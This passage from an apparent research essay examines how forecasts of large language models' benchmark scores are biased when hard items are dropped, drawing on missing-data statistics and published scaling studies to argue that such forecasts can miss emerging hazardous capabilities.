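ByteDance also requires f to pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The 2025 version of *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* justifies this by noting that a model with 0% or 100% on the full test must have the same score on the subset. That is true, but f maps subset scores to full-test scores. Requiring f to pass through (1, 1) therefore assumes that a model that solves every item in the subset also solves every dropped item. Such a model could still fail many of the dropped items, particularly if some have wrong answer keys.

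The researchers justify the mapping by arguing that kept and dropped items usually contain the same types of question and differ mainly in difficulty, so a model that does better on the kept items should also do better on the dropped ones. This is reasonable for a mathematics test, but harder to accept when the dropped items need a skill that the others do not. For example, the kept items might be questions about computer security, while the dropped ones require writing a working exploit.

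### How large a jump could the MATH forecast have missed?

We can check the hidden score using ByteDance's published errors. On MATH, the forecast was off by 0.84 points for the predictable subset and by 0.79 points for the full test. The subset makes up 76.8% of the test, so its error contributes 0.768 × 0.84, or about 0.65 points, to the full-test error. The dropped items account for the rest.

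The dropped items' contribution was largest if the two published errors had opposite signs, at 0.79 + 0.65 = 1.44 points. Dividing that by the dropped items' share of the test, 0.232, gives an error of about 6 points in their average score. If the published errors had the same sign, the error in that average was only 0.6 points.

So the target's average on the dropped MATH items was within about 6 points of what the method implied. This counts against a large hidden jump in that average, on a test where the method dropped many of the hardest items. Few other published results bear directly on the question.

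An average can still hide large changes on a few items. ByteDance dropped about 1,160 of the 5,000 MATH items, and a 6-point change in the average for those items equals about 70 of them going from never solved to always solved. If only ten of them involved a dangerous skill, mastering all ten would move the average by less than one point. Lower scores on other items could also offset gains.

### Why the anchor model matters

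The MATH result also depends on scores from Qwen2-72B, a larger open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers used these scores to help determine the curve f, and they call such a model an anchor. Its scores show directly how a strong model's result on the full test relates to its result on the predictable subset.

Without the anchor, the error on MATH was 3.99 points instead of 0.79. The forecast for the subset stays the same, because the anchor affects only the mapping, so the calculation for the dropped items can be repeated for both versions of the forecast:

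| Test set | Items dropped | Error in the dropped items' average, with anchor | Same error, without anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | about 3,030 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | 1.5 to 2.7 points |
| MATH | about 1,160 | 0.6 to 6 points | 14 to 20 points |
| MMLU-Pro | about 680 | 4 to 46 points | 2 to 45 points |

On MATH, the average that the small models alone implied for the dropped items was off by at least 14 points. ByteDance reports only the size of the errors in its comparison, so the target may have done better or worse on these items than the small models implied. Either way, this is a serious miss on the hard items, but it appears as a modest error of 4 points on the full test.

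On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the method dropped so few items that they hardly affect the total, so a total error of 1.39 points is compatible with almost any error on them. Keeping a large share of items makes the full-test forecast safer but nearly useless as a check on the dropped items.

The anchor improved the forecasts on six of the eight test sets and slightly worsened them on the other two. Without the anchor, the mean error was 2.65 points, compared with 2.24 for the simpler variant that forecasts each cluster and averages the results. This suggests that filtering and mapping reduce error only when the forecaster has a good anchor.

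Qwen2-72B was a very good anchor because it was so much like the target. It had about the same number of parameters, and the two models' scores were within 6 points of each other on every test set:

| Test set | ByteDance's 70B target | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 53.1% |
| BBH | 81.7% | 80.1% |
| AGIEval | 58.2% | 64.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.3% | 56.9% |

The anchor does not seem to need the same training data as the target model. The 2025 version of *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* compares Qwen2-72B with an in-house anchor trained on ByteDance's own data mix. The mean error was 1.59 points with Qwen2-72B, 1.63 with the in-house anchor, and 3.96 with no anchor. The anchor evidently does need to be strong enough to show how models at the target's level perform on the dropped items.

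A developer catching up with competitors can usually find a model like that, but a developer building the world's most capable model cannot, because no existing model has reached the planned level. Its best anchor is a weaker model, perhaps its own previous one, and beyond that point only the assumed endpoint at (1, 1) constrains the curve.

In the same invented case, the best existing model scores 58% on the subset and 48% on the full test, and the developer forecasts that its new model will score 70% on the subset. Two smooth curves pass through the best model's scores and fit all the existing models equally well. One gives a forecast of 60% on the full test, which implies that the new model will solve 27% of the dropped items. The other gives 66%, which implies that it will solve 53% of them.

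This limits how far ByteDance's success applies to safety. Safety teams most need a forecast when the target would be the first model of its kind, but in that case no anchor as capable as the target exists. If such an anchor does exist, they can test it directly for hazardous capabilities and have less need of a forecast.

The researchers also say the method does poorly when the target has only about 10 billion parameters and the small models have at most about 2 billion, because the small models then show little or no ability on many of the items. In that case, they recommend methods that extrapolate each item separately from very large numbers of attempts. The same problem would presumably affect a set of much larger models if the test were hard enough.

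### Methods that keep the hard items

More recent work tries to get information out of hard items instead of dropping them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (*Item Response Scaling Laws*, 2026) use a model from educational testing in which each AI model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty z. The chance of a correct answer is σ(d(θ − z)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and d measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so a forecaster can extend that line and predict a separate score for each item.

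For an item with z = 3 and d = 1, a model with ability −2 succeeds 0.7% of the time and one with ability 2 succeeds 27% of the time. This makes the forecast for the hard items explicit, so anyone can check it against the target's results. Truong and colleagues estimate difficulties from the probabilities that 6,612 saved versions of existing models give to the correct answers. However, if all of those models do very badly on an item, its difficulty will be hard to estimate precisely.

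Van Adrichem and colleagues use another way to get a signal from small models, which is to give them hints. For GSM8K, they combined each small Delphi model's token predictions with those of a stronger teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was given the worked solution. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, they forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points, while a standard curve was off by 13. Because the teacher is given the solution, it doesn't need to be as capable as the target model, which avoids part of the anchor problem.

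Across several model families and test sets, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. But van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main comparisons the cases where every model in a family scored zero on the original test, so those comparisons provide little evidence about how often the method would forecast a rise that doesn't happen.

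## When dropping items biases a forecast

Survey researchers and medical statisticians have developed a theory of missing data that shows when a forecast based on selected test items will go wrong. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 40% of top economics papers report missing data and that about 70% of those drop observations because of it. Whether dropping data does harm depends mostly on why the data are missing.

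### Three reasons a score can be missing

The usual classification of missing data goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which sets out when an analyst can ignore why the data are missing. Suppose, for example, that a developer has small-model scores on every test item but large-model scores on only some.

Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any of the scores. For example, a disk failure might destroy the large model's results on 20 random items. The surviving items are a random sample of the test, so their average differs from the full test's average only by chance. This term came later than the others. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's 1976 paper used a different condition, "observed at random", for the data that the analyst does have.

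Data are missing at random if, given the recorded data, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. Suppose the large model is expensive to run, so the developer tests it on every item that a small model has solved but on only a random fifth of the rest. The large model's average score will be too high because most of the tested items are easier ones. But the developer can correct this, since the hard items it tested are a random sample of all the hard ones. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* describes a similar case in a calculus course, where students with low scores on a first test are more likely to drop out before the final. The final scores are missing at random if, among students with the same first score, dropping out is unrelated to how they would have done on the final.

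Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after we account for everything recorded. This would happen if the developer tested the large model on every item and then deleted the alarmingly high scores. We could not tell from the remaining results how high the deleted scores were.

An item's class also depends on which data the analyst has. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines these classes relative to a chosen set of variables. In the example of the expensive model, the developer has the small-model scores that explain the gaps. For an outside reader who sees only the large model's results, that model's absent scores are missing not at random. This is one reason to publish the small-model scores along with a forecast.

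### Two errors in one forecast

For each item, let R be 1 if the forecaster keeps it and 0 if the forecaster drops it. Let X be the list of small-model scores on the item, and let Y be the target model's pass rate on it.

In an ordinary missing-data problem, the analyst knows Y wherever R is 1, but in a forecast made before training, Y is unknown for every item because the target model does not exist yet. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which its method for estimating model ability and item difficulty held up under different patterns and rates of missing results. But the forecaster's problem is harder than filling scattered gaps in a table of models and items, because the target model's whole row is empty.

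A forecast can therefore be wrong for two separate reasons. Let F be the forecast for the kept items, μ1 the target's true average on them, and μ its true average on the whole test. If people read F as a forecast for the whole test, the error is

F − μ = (F − μ1) + (μ1 − μ)

The term F − μ1 is the extrapolation error, and μ1 − μ is the selection error, which remains even if the forecaster predicts every kept item perfectly. Suppose the forecast (F) is 63%, and the target scores 60% on the kept items (μ1) and 55% on the full test (μ). The total error is 8 percentage points, 3 from extrapolation and 5 from selection.

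The two errors can also cancel, so a forecast that matches the full-test score may still contain two large errors. With the same results, a forecast of 55% would match the full-test score even though it was 5 points too low for the kept items. To isolate the effect of selection, assume for now that the extrapolation is perfect, so F equals μ1.

### Missing at random, but impossible to reweight

The simplest automatic rule drops an item if no small model ever solved it. This rule uses only the small-model scores (X), so it treats two items with the same scores the same way, however the target model later performs on them. Once we know X, whether an item was dropped (R) gives no further information about the target model's result on it (Y), so the dropped items are formally missing at random.

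This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the usual corrections also need a condition called positivity. For every set of small-model scores that occurs in the test, the forecaster must have some chance of keeping an item with those scores:

Pr(R = 1 | X = x) > 0

The rule violates this condition for items with all-zero scores, because the forecaster never keeps any of them. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) explains that the violation matters even when data are missing at random, because there are no observed counterparts to use to fill in the missing values.

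For example, suppose a test has 60 easier items, on which the target scores 70%, and 40 items that small models never solve, on which it scores 20%. Its full score is 50%. The standard correction, inverse probability weighting, divides each kept item's weight by the probability that the forecaster would keep it:

| Hard items kept | Plain average of kept items | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|
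| All 40 | 50% | 50% |
| A random 20 | 57.5% | 50% |
| None | 70% | 70% |

If a forecaster keeps a random half of the hard items, counting each of those twice corrects the bias. This correction changes nothing if the forecaster drops all the hard items, because every remaining item had a 100% chance of being kept and so counts only once.

The same problem arises in medicine. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2022) discusses diabetes trials in which doctors give a patient extra "rescue" medication if and only if a measure of blood sugar passes a threshold. Researchers may want to know how all patients would have done without it, but no patient above the threshold went without. If researchers calculate the weights correctly, they get the plain average of the patients who did not need rescue, which is generally biased. More data of the same kind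 do not help. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* distinguishes gaps that arise by chance in a small sample from structural gaps, which remain however large the sample is. Likewise, a forecaster who wrote a thousand more test items would still drop every one that small models never solved.

Keeping a few all-zero items at random would technically satisfy positivity, but the forecaster would still have no trend to extrapolate. Information about how models score on these items at larger scale has to come from another source, such as an anchor model.

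### Extending the pattern to items without data

A forecaster can instead study how Y depends on X where there are data, and extend the pattern to items with all-zero scores. Under Rubin's theory, this is permissible when data are missing at random and the fitted model is right. But the data give no basis for judging whether the model is right for the all-zero items, a point Olarte Parra and colleagues make about the rescued patients.

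Zivich, Shook-Sa and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Accounting for Missing Data in Public Health Research*. They wanted to estimate the average systolic blood pressure of Americans aged 2 to 17, but the national survey they used measured it only in those aged 8 and over. Children under 8 made up 34% of the weighted sample.

| Method | Estimated average (mm Hg) |
|---|---|
| Use only children with measurements | 104.7 |
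| Extend a straight line from ages 8–17 down to age 2 | 101.6 |
| Use published figures for ages 2–7 | 100.5 |

If the published figures are right, the straight line removed about three-quarters of the error. The researchers could check the line against the older children, but they could not use the survey to check whether it also held for the younger ones.

Test items are harder to handle than ages in one respect. A three-year-old and a seven-year-old have different recorded ages, so the line gives them different predictions. But items that every small model fails have identical recorded scores, so a forecast based on those scores is the same for an item that is just too hard for the small models and for one that has no correct answer. At best, that forecast is the average for the group.

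The natural stand-ins for the dropped items are the items that small models barely solved. Survey researchers similarly use people who were hard to reach as a guide to those they never reached. Koch and Blohm (2016) warn in *Nonresponse Bias* that researchers usually don't test whether the two groups are alike, and cite evidence that they can differ.

Luck reduces the problem a little, because some hard items stay in the test by chance. If one small model makes 100 attempts at each item, about 63% of items with a true pass rate of 1% will stay in by being passed at least once, and they can represent the others. But only about one in a thousand items with a true pass rate of 0.001% will stay in. The forecaster could not tell that this item should count a thousand times, because the recorded data don't include true pass rates.

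### When the missing score itself matters

An automatic filter that uses only small-model scores does not make the data missing not at random, but people's decisions can.

An analyst's judgement can introduce this bias. A researcher might remove items by hand because they look odd, and that impression may draw on experience with large models that X doesn't include. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as selection on an unobserved factor that also affects the outcome. The problem is more direct if the forecaster adjusts the filter after seeing the target's results, because R then depends on Y itself.

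Selective publication can have the same effect. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiles a table of published test scores for many models, but only 23.3% of its cells are filled. Scores are missing not at random if a developer leaves out a test because its model did badly or dangerously well on it. Popular models and popular tests are also over-represented in the table, but this alone does not mean that scores are missing not at random, because an analyst can record popularity.

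Safety training makes models refuse some questions, and a refusal to answer a question about pathogens does not show whether the model could have answered it. If evaluators drop refusals, and the model refuses more often on questions it could answer, the remaining scores understate its ability. Counting refusals as failures also understates it. Evaluators may also withhold hazardous items from publication because models do well on them, so outside readers see only the less worrying items.

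Researchers can occasionally measure the effect of dropping answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can detect interventions on their own computation, comparing real interventions with sham ones. Some answers were too garbled to score. For Mistral-7B, the share of garbled answers was 6.7 percentage points higher after real interventions than after sham ones. Counting those answers as no evidence of detection, instead of dropping them, lowered its detection score by 0.25. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 2.7 points, and the score changed by only 0.0004. Dropping answers had favoured the models slightly overall, but neither method produced convincing evidence of detection.

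### The size of the bias

The bias from dropping items follows from the same weighted average that gave the hidden score for ByteDance's dropped items. With π again the share of items kept, and μ0 the target's average on the dropped items, the full-test average is

μ = πμ1 + (1 − π)μ0

Subtracting this from μ1 gives

μ1 − μ = (1 − π)(μ1 − μ0)

The bias is the share of items dropped times the difference between the average for the kept items and the average for the dropped items. Koch and Blohm give the same formula for surveys, with nonrespondents in place of dropped items.

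The share of items dropped is therefore a poor guide by itself to the size of the bias. If a forecaster drops 5% of the items, and the target scores 60 points lower on those than on the rest, the forecast overstates the full score by 3 points. If the forecaster drops 40%, and the target scores only 2 points lower on those, the forecast overstates it by 0.8 points. For surveys, the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who did not respond and the size of the bias.

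When keeping an item depends partly on luck, the formula can be generalized by giving each item its own probability p of being kept. The expected bias is then approximately the covariance of p and Y divided by the average p. Suppose half the items have a 90% chance of being kept and a target score of 70%, while the other half have a 30% chance and a target score of 30%. The covariance is 0.06 and the average p is 0.6, so the average score of the kept items will be about 10 points above the true average of 50%.

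This version shows that the bias arises whenever p and Y are correlated, even if neither causes the other. In Koch and Blohm's example of an election survey, interest in politics affects both whether people respond and how they vote. Similarly, the difficulty of a test item lowers both the small models' scores and the target's, so a forecaster who drops all-zero items will usually overstate the target's score on the full test.

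### Level and growth

The same forecast can overstate how good a model will be and understate how much it will improve. Suppose a forecaster keeps 75 of a test's 100 items:

| Items | Largest small model | Target model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 kept items | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 25 dropped items | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| Full test | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

The kept items overstate the final level by 5 points, because the dropped items are still harder for the target. They understate the gain by 5 points, because the dropped items started at zero and rose faster. The bias formula gives 0.25 × (60 − 40) = 5 for the level and 0.25 × (20 − 40) = −5 for the gain.

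When the dropped items start at zero, their gain equals their final score. In this example, the kept items overstate both the level and the gain if the target scores below 20% on the dropped items. They understate both if it scores above 60%. Between those values, they overstate the level but understate the gain. This range widens as the kept items approach a perfect score and have less room to rise. If they went from 85% to 95%, the range would be 10% to 95%.

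A developer deciding whether existing safeguards will be enough for the next model may find the gain in score more useful than the final score, and the forecast could understate that gain. Comparing the forecast with the target model's final score on the full test would show the opposite error, an overestimate.

Comparisons between generations of models can also mislead if the kept items change. Suppose that for its next model the developer uses larger small models, which solve 15 of the 25 items it had to drop before. The new target model scores 64% on the original 75 items and 40% on the 15 added ones, or 60% on all 90. The published score is still 60%, although the new model scores 4 points higher than the previous one on the original items.

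Surveys have had this problem with volunteering. The National Research Council reports that people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, so their share of respondents probably grew as response rates fell. Researchers used this to explain why survey estimates of volunteering did not show the decline seen in other measures of social capital.

### Averages and single items

How much the dropped items matter depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. The National Research Council stresses that bias is a property of a particular estimate, not of a whole survey. Similarly, the remaining items may be good enough for forecasting an average score but useless for forecasting whether a model will acquire any dangerous ability.

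For example, suppose a forecaster drops 15 items from a test of 164, the same numbers as in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. Each dropped item has some chance of being one that the target can solve:

| Chance for each dropped item | Expected contribution to the full-test score | Chance that the target solves at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 14% |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 54% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 79% |
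| 20% | 1.8 points | 96% |

If the target has a 10% chance of solving each of the 15 dropped items, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. Yet including those items would raise its expected score by less than a point, which is smaller than the typical error of even a good forecast.

The chance of at least one success depends heavily on whether the items are independent. If all 15 depend on the same missing skill, the target will solve all of them or none, and that chance is only 10%. The expected contribution to the score is still 0.9 points. To estimate the chance of a success, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the items are related as well as how hard they are.

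A danger may also require several abilities together. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and the kept items cover four of them. If the target succeeds at each of those four 90% of the time, it gets through all four 66% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is zero if it cannot do the dropped step and 59% if it does that step as well as the others. An accurate forecast for the four kept steps does not narrow that range.

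### Items that rise by luck

So far the forecast for the kept items has been perfect, but the filter can bias that forecast too. If a forecaster keeps items because their measured scores rise, some of those scores will have risen by luck, and the fitted trend will be too steep.

Suppose one small model has ten times the compute of another. Both have true pass rates close to 50% on every item, but the larger model's is 5 points higher. If each model makes 100 attempts on each item, the measured gain per item will have a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone, and about 76% of the items will show a rise. If the forecaster keeps only those items, their average measured gain will be about 7.9 points instead of 5. A forecaster who extends that gain in a straight line over three more tenfold increases in compute will predict a gain of 24 points, when the true trend would give 15.

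Selection causes this extrapolation error, which would appear even if the kept and dropped items were identical in every other way. The forecaster can remove much of it by choosing items with one set of attempts and fitting the trend to another, since luck in the first set does not carry over to the second. But this does not remove luck in training, because a saved version of a model that happens to be unusually good at an item will do well on it in both sets. Filtering groups of items, as *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* does, should also reduce the error, because some of the luck averages out within each group.

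A rule that removes zeros, as OpenAI's did, can bias the trend the other way. Suppose the smallest model has a true pass rate of 0.5% on a group of items and makes 100 attempts at each. It will solve about 39% of them at least once, and its measured rate on those will average 1.3%. A larger model with a true rate of 5% will solve almost all of the items at least once, so its measured rate will be about 5%. The true increase is tenfold, but the measured increase is only about fourfold, so the forecaster would underestimate how steeply the pass rate is rising.

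### When dropping items is harmless

Dropping items doesn't change an average score if the target would do equally well on the kept and dropped items. Random losses meet this condition, apart from chance differences, and researchers can sometimes check whether losses look random. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) dropped 181 of 4,576 models because their results were incomplete, after finding no link between missing results and the models' size, publication date or overall performance. Because only 4% of the models were dropped, even a fairly large difference between them and the rest would have had little effect on an average. A forecaster who drops all-zero items can't treat the losses as random, because those items differ from the rest in the scores the forecast uses.

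A forecaster can also correct for differences between the kept and dropped items by reweighting the kept ones, if they include counterparts for every kind of dropped item. In an example from the National Research Council, women were more likely than men to answer an education survey. Weighting the answers by sex solved the problem because enough men had answered to represent those who hadn't. For a forecast of growth, the kept and dropped items must have the same average gain, which is a separate requirement from having the same final score.

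Dropping a broken item can improve a test, but the forecaster has to read the question and check the answer key to know it is broken.

A forecaster can also say openly that the forecast covers only the kept items. Zivich and colleagues note that they could have estimated average blood pressure only for ages 8 to 17. That estimate would have been valid but would have answered a different question.

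Matching averages are not enough to forecast whether a model will gain any dangerous ability. The forecaster also needs good reason to think either that the target will solve none of the dropped items or that the kept items cover the same abilities. Dropping nine of ten nearly identical phishing tasks loses little, but dropping the only task that requires writing a working exploit leaves that ability out of the forecast.

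## How many tasks scale irregularly

The bias from dropping test items depends partly on how many a forecaster drops. Researchers have estimated how common irregular scaling is, but mostly for whole tasks rather than single items. A task here is a set of similar items, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell. The other 28 scaled irregularly. The scores came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, for which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text datasets.

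The tasks came from the company MosaicML's evaluation suite and include common-sense questions, reading tests, arithmetic and logic puzzles. Nobody picked them for scaling badly, so the 39% is not the result of selecting odd cases. But they are also not a random sample of the abilities developers care about.

### Six patterns

Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks into six patterns. The last column is an assessment of what each one could hide from a forecaster.

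| Pattern | The score as loss improves | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises with little variation around the trend | A break in the trend beyond the largest small model |
| Noisy | Rises, but varies greatly around the trend | The size of the rise |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or varies too much to show a trend | Any later rise |
| Inverse | Falls | A later reversal |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | The direction of the next change |
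| Breakthrough | Starts flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | Little, because the rise is already visible |

Trendless tasks are probably the biggest worry for a safety team. Suppose seven models of increasing size score 25%, 26%, 25%, 25%, 48%, 70% and 71% on a test with four options per question. Someone with all seven scores would call this a breakthrough, but a forecaster who had trained only the four smallest models would call the task trendless and might well drop it. Falling scores can also precede a rise, as they did on Hindsight Neglect.

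But we shouldn't expect all 28 irregular tasks to jump. Some may stay flat in models of any size, and some may be broken. The suite's version of SIQA, a test of social common sense, had a wrong answer key. Lourie and colleagues say they did not examine that task, although their two groups of tasks still add up to 46. Removing one task would change the 39% by about a point.

Lourie and colleagues also sorted the tasks informally, with no numerical cut-off between, say, "predictable" and "noisy". They defend this on the grounds that researchers might disagree about formal criteria too. That's fair, but another team could easily have counted 15 or 22 predictable tasks.

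### Which tasks the original forecast kept

Gadre and colleagues included only 17 of the 46 tasks in their headline forecast. These were the tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored at least 10 percentage points above chance.

This rule depends on how high small models score, not on the shape of the curve, so it doesn't select the same set of tasks as the later sorting. It kept CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, which Lourie and colleagues class as nonmonotonic. At most 16 of the 17 kept tasks can therefore be among the 18 predictable ones, so the rule must have dropped at least two tasks that improved smoothly.

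A task could also pass by luck. There were 24 models of the relevant size, and one of the kept tasks, Novel Concepts, has only 32 questions. If 24 models guessed independently on 32 four-option questions, the probability that at least one scored 10 points above chance would be about 87%. Real models' guesses are not independent, so the true probability would be lower, and Novel Concepts may have passed because a model had real ability at it. Still, a rule that requires only one good score is weak protection against noise on such a short test.

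Gadre and colleagues then forecast the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with 20 times more compute than they used for the fit. The misses below are relative to the actual error rate, so if a model gets 30% of answers wrong, a miss of 80% means the forecast was either 54% or 6%.

| Forecast | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (kept) | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
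| LAMBADA (kept) | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| HellaSwag (kept) | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| OpenBook QA (dropped) | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Average of the 17 kept tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

Individual tasks were hard to forecast, even though their average was easy. Forecasts missed by less on OpenBook QA, which failed the rule, than on HellaSwag, which passed it. This may be because scores near chance change very little, so they are easy to forecast while they stay there.

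Even when Gadre and colleagues kept all 46 tasks, their forecast of the average error rate was off by less than 3% in relative terms. Their claim that models "scale reliably" is about averages, so it is compatible with the later finding that most individual tasks don't. But a small error in the average still leaves room for a large error on one task. If the average error rate were 60%, a relative error of 3% would be 1.8 percentage points, so the forecast for one task could be wrong by 83 points if the other 45 were exact.

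At least one dropped task covers abilities that larger models later acquired. Gadre and colleagues left out MMLU because their models scored close to chance on it. ByteDance's 70-billion-parameter model later scored 57% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. We can't tell from this whether the rise was sudden, but the near-chance scores were a poor guide to how larger models would perform.

### The same task can change pattern

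The most important result for the theory of selection concerns ten tasks that also appear in DataDecide, another family of open models. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 saved versions of DataDecide models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same text they used for the first family. They highlight three tasks on which results differed between the two families.

Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first family but followed a clean trend in DataDecide. The two test suites used different prompts and different numbers of answer options for this task, and Lourie and colleagues did not isolate which difference mattered. Performance on MMLU rose in both families, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise were very different.

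BoolQ looked trendless in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was visible in the first family, which covered a wider range. Suppose a score rises by 12 points as loss falls from 4.5 to 2.5, and individual models' scores vary by 3 points around that trend. Between losses of 3.2 and 3.0, the trend would raise the score by only about 1 point, so the variation would hide it.

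Whether a task is predictable therefore depends on the prompt and the models as well as the task itself. A developer can't safely reuse a published list of predictable tasks, and two developers who apply the same filter to the same test may end up forecasting different things. However, a wider range of models or a better prompt may let a forecaster keep a task they would otherwise drop.

More tightly controlled experiments may also give cleaner curves. Gadre and colleagues deliberately varied the ratio of training tokens to parameters, from 5 to 640. Krajewski and colleagues kept that ratio fixed and found that a simple law worked for models of up to 17 billion parameters, though their fit left out the flat part of each curve, where scores are close to chance.

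Poor tuning is another possible source of irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings. Only 7.9% of the settings for a 4-million-parameter model came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. Badly tuned small models can easily distort a trend in compute. They are a less convincing explanation for the 28 irregular tasks, because Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted those scores against loss. If models with equal loss have equal abilities, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and the score that goes with it, so its point stays on the curve.

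### Fitting the irregular curves instead

A forecaster can also keep the irregular tasks and use a more flexible method. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 9,504 records of how accuracy changed during training, from 144 training runs and 66 tasks. The network uses a model's past accuracy on a task and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text to predict the model's later accuracy, with a range of uncertainty. Unlike the usual formulas, it doesn't assume the accuracy curve has a particular shape.

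Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. That is impressive, because Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The gains varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Always predict the task's past average | S-shaped curve | Curve that allows a break | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
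| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

BoolQ remained hard to forecast with every method. On MMLU, the S-shaped curve was barely better than assuming no change. MMLU heavily influences the overall figure, since the 66 tasks seem to be nine ordinary tests plus MMLU's 57 subjects. Small models tend to score near chance on those subjects, which makes a low error easier to achieve.

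The network's task is also easier than forecasting before training, because Hu and colleagues give it the first 20% of a training run and have it predict the rest. A developer could use these predictions as an early warning during training, but not to decide whether to start.

The network's uncertainty ranges may be its most useful output for safety. Ranges that should have contained 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%, so they were only slightly too narrow. But the network was trained on scaling curves from models of up to 1 billion parameters, and there is little reason to trust its ranges for a kind of rise that those models never showed.

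### How often larger models do worse

Falling scores seem to be much less common than irregular scaling as a whole. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that larger models did worse on 12 of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench, or about 6%. The Inverse Scaling Prize can't be used to estimate this rate, because its organisers asked people to look for such tasks.

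Hakim also compared 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 individual items, about 300 from each of five common tests. On 115 of the items (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with more than 70 billion. The share of such items ranged from 3.9% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU to 11.3% on BoolQ.

The overall rate may be too high. Each model answered each item only once, so an item could have been counted because a few large models got it wrong by chance. All 115 gaps favour the small models because the items were selected for having such gaps, so the shared direction is not evidence of the systematic effect that Hakim takes it to indicate.

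Hakim then asked seven of the models for shorter answers to the 115 items. The small models' lead shrank from 44 points to 15, and the large models moved ahead on the items from GSM8K and MMLU. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability to answer correctly and that their long answers had caused the mistakes. This may be partly right, but the items were in the sample because large models had failed them under the original prompt. If some of the original gap was luck, almost any new prompt would be expected to raise the large models' accuracy and lower the small models'. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the small models' fell by 3. A neutral rewording of the prompt, with no request for brevity, would have helped to separate the effect of shorter answers from luck.

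### Applying these rates to hazardous capabilities

These studies give a rough idea of how much a filter might drop. They don't show how dangerous the dropped part is, and the rates are hard to apply to tests of hazardous capabilities for several reasons.

The share of tasks that scale irregularly can differ from the share of items that do. For example, if a task has 100 items and each goes from never solved to always solved at a different model size, every item jumps but the task's score rises smoothly. The share of items that ByteDance's method dropped also varied widely between tests.

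The models behind the 39% figure were also small and had only been pretrained. Larger models would probably start to improve on some of the tasks that showed no trend, and scores on other tasks would level off as they approached 100%.

Task format also matters. Of the 46 tasks, 31 are ordinary multiple-choice tests, which Schaeffer and colleagues found hard to forecast because of the wrong answer options. Gadre and colleagues' rule kept only 8 of those 31, compared with 8 of the 13 tasks on which the model writes its own answer. A realistic hacking task has no answer options, which might make it easier to forecast. But it also requires many correct steps in a row, which could keep scores at zero until models are larger.

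MosaicML's suite labels four of its tasks "safety", and the rule dropped all four. This shows that a rule based only on scores can remove a whole category of tasks without anyone intending it. It is not evidence that filters remove dangerous skills, because three of the tasks test for social bias and the fourth tests whether a model can recognise personal information.

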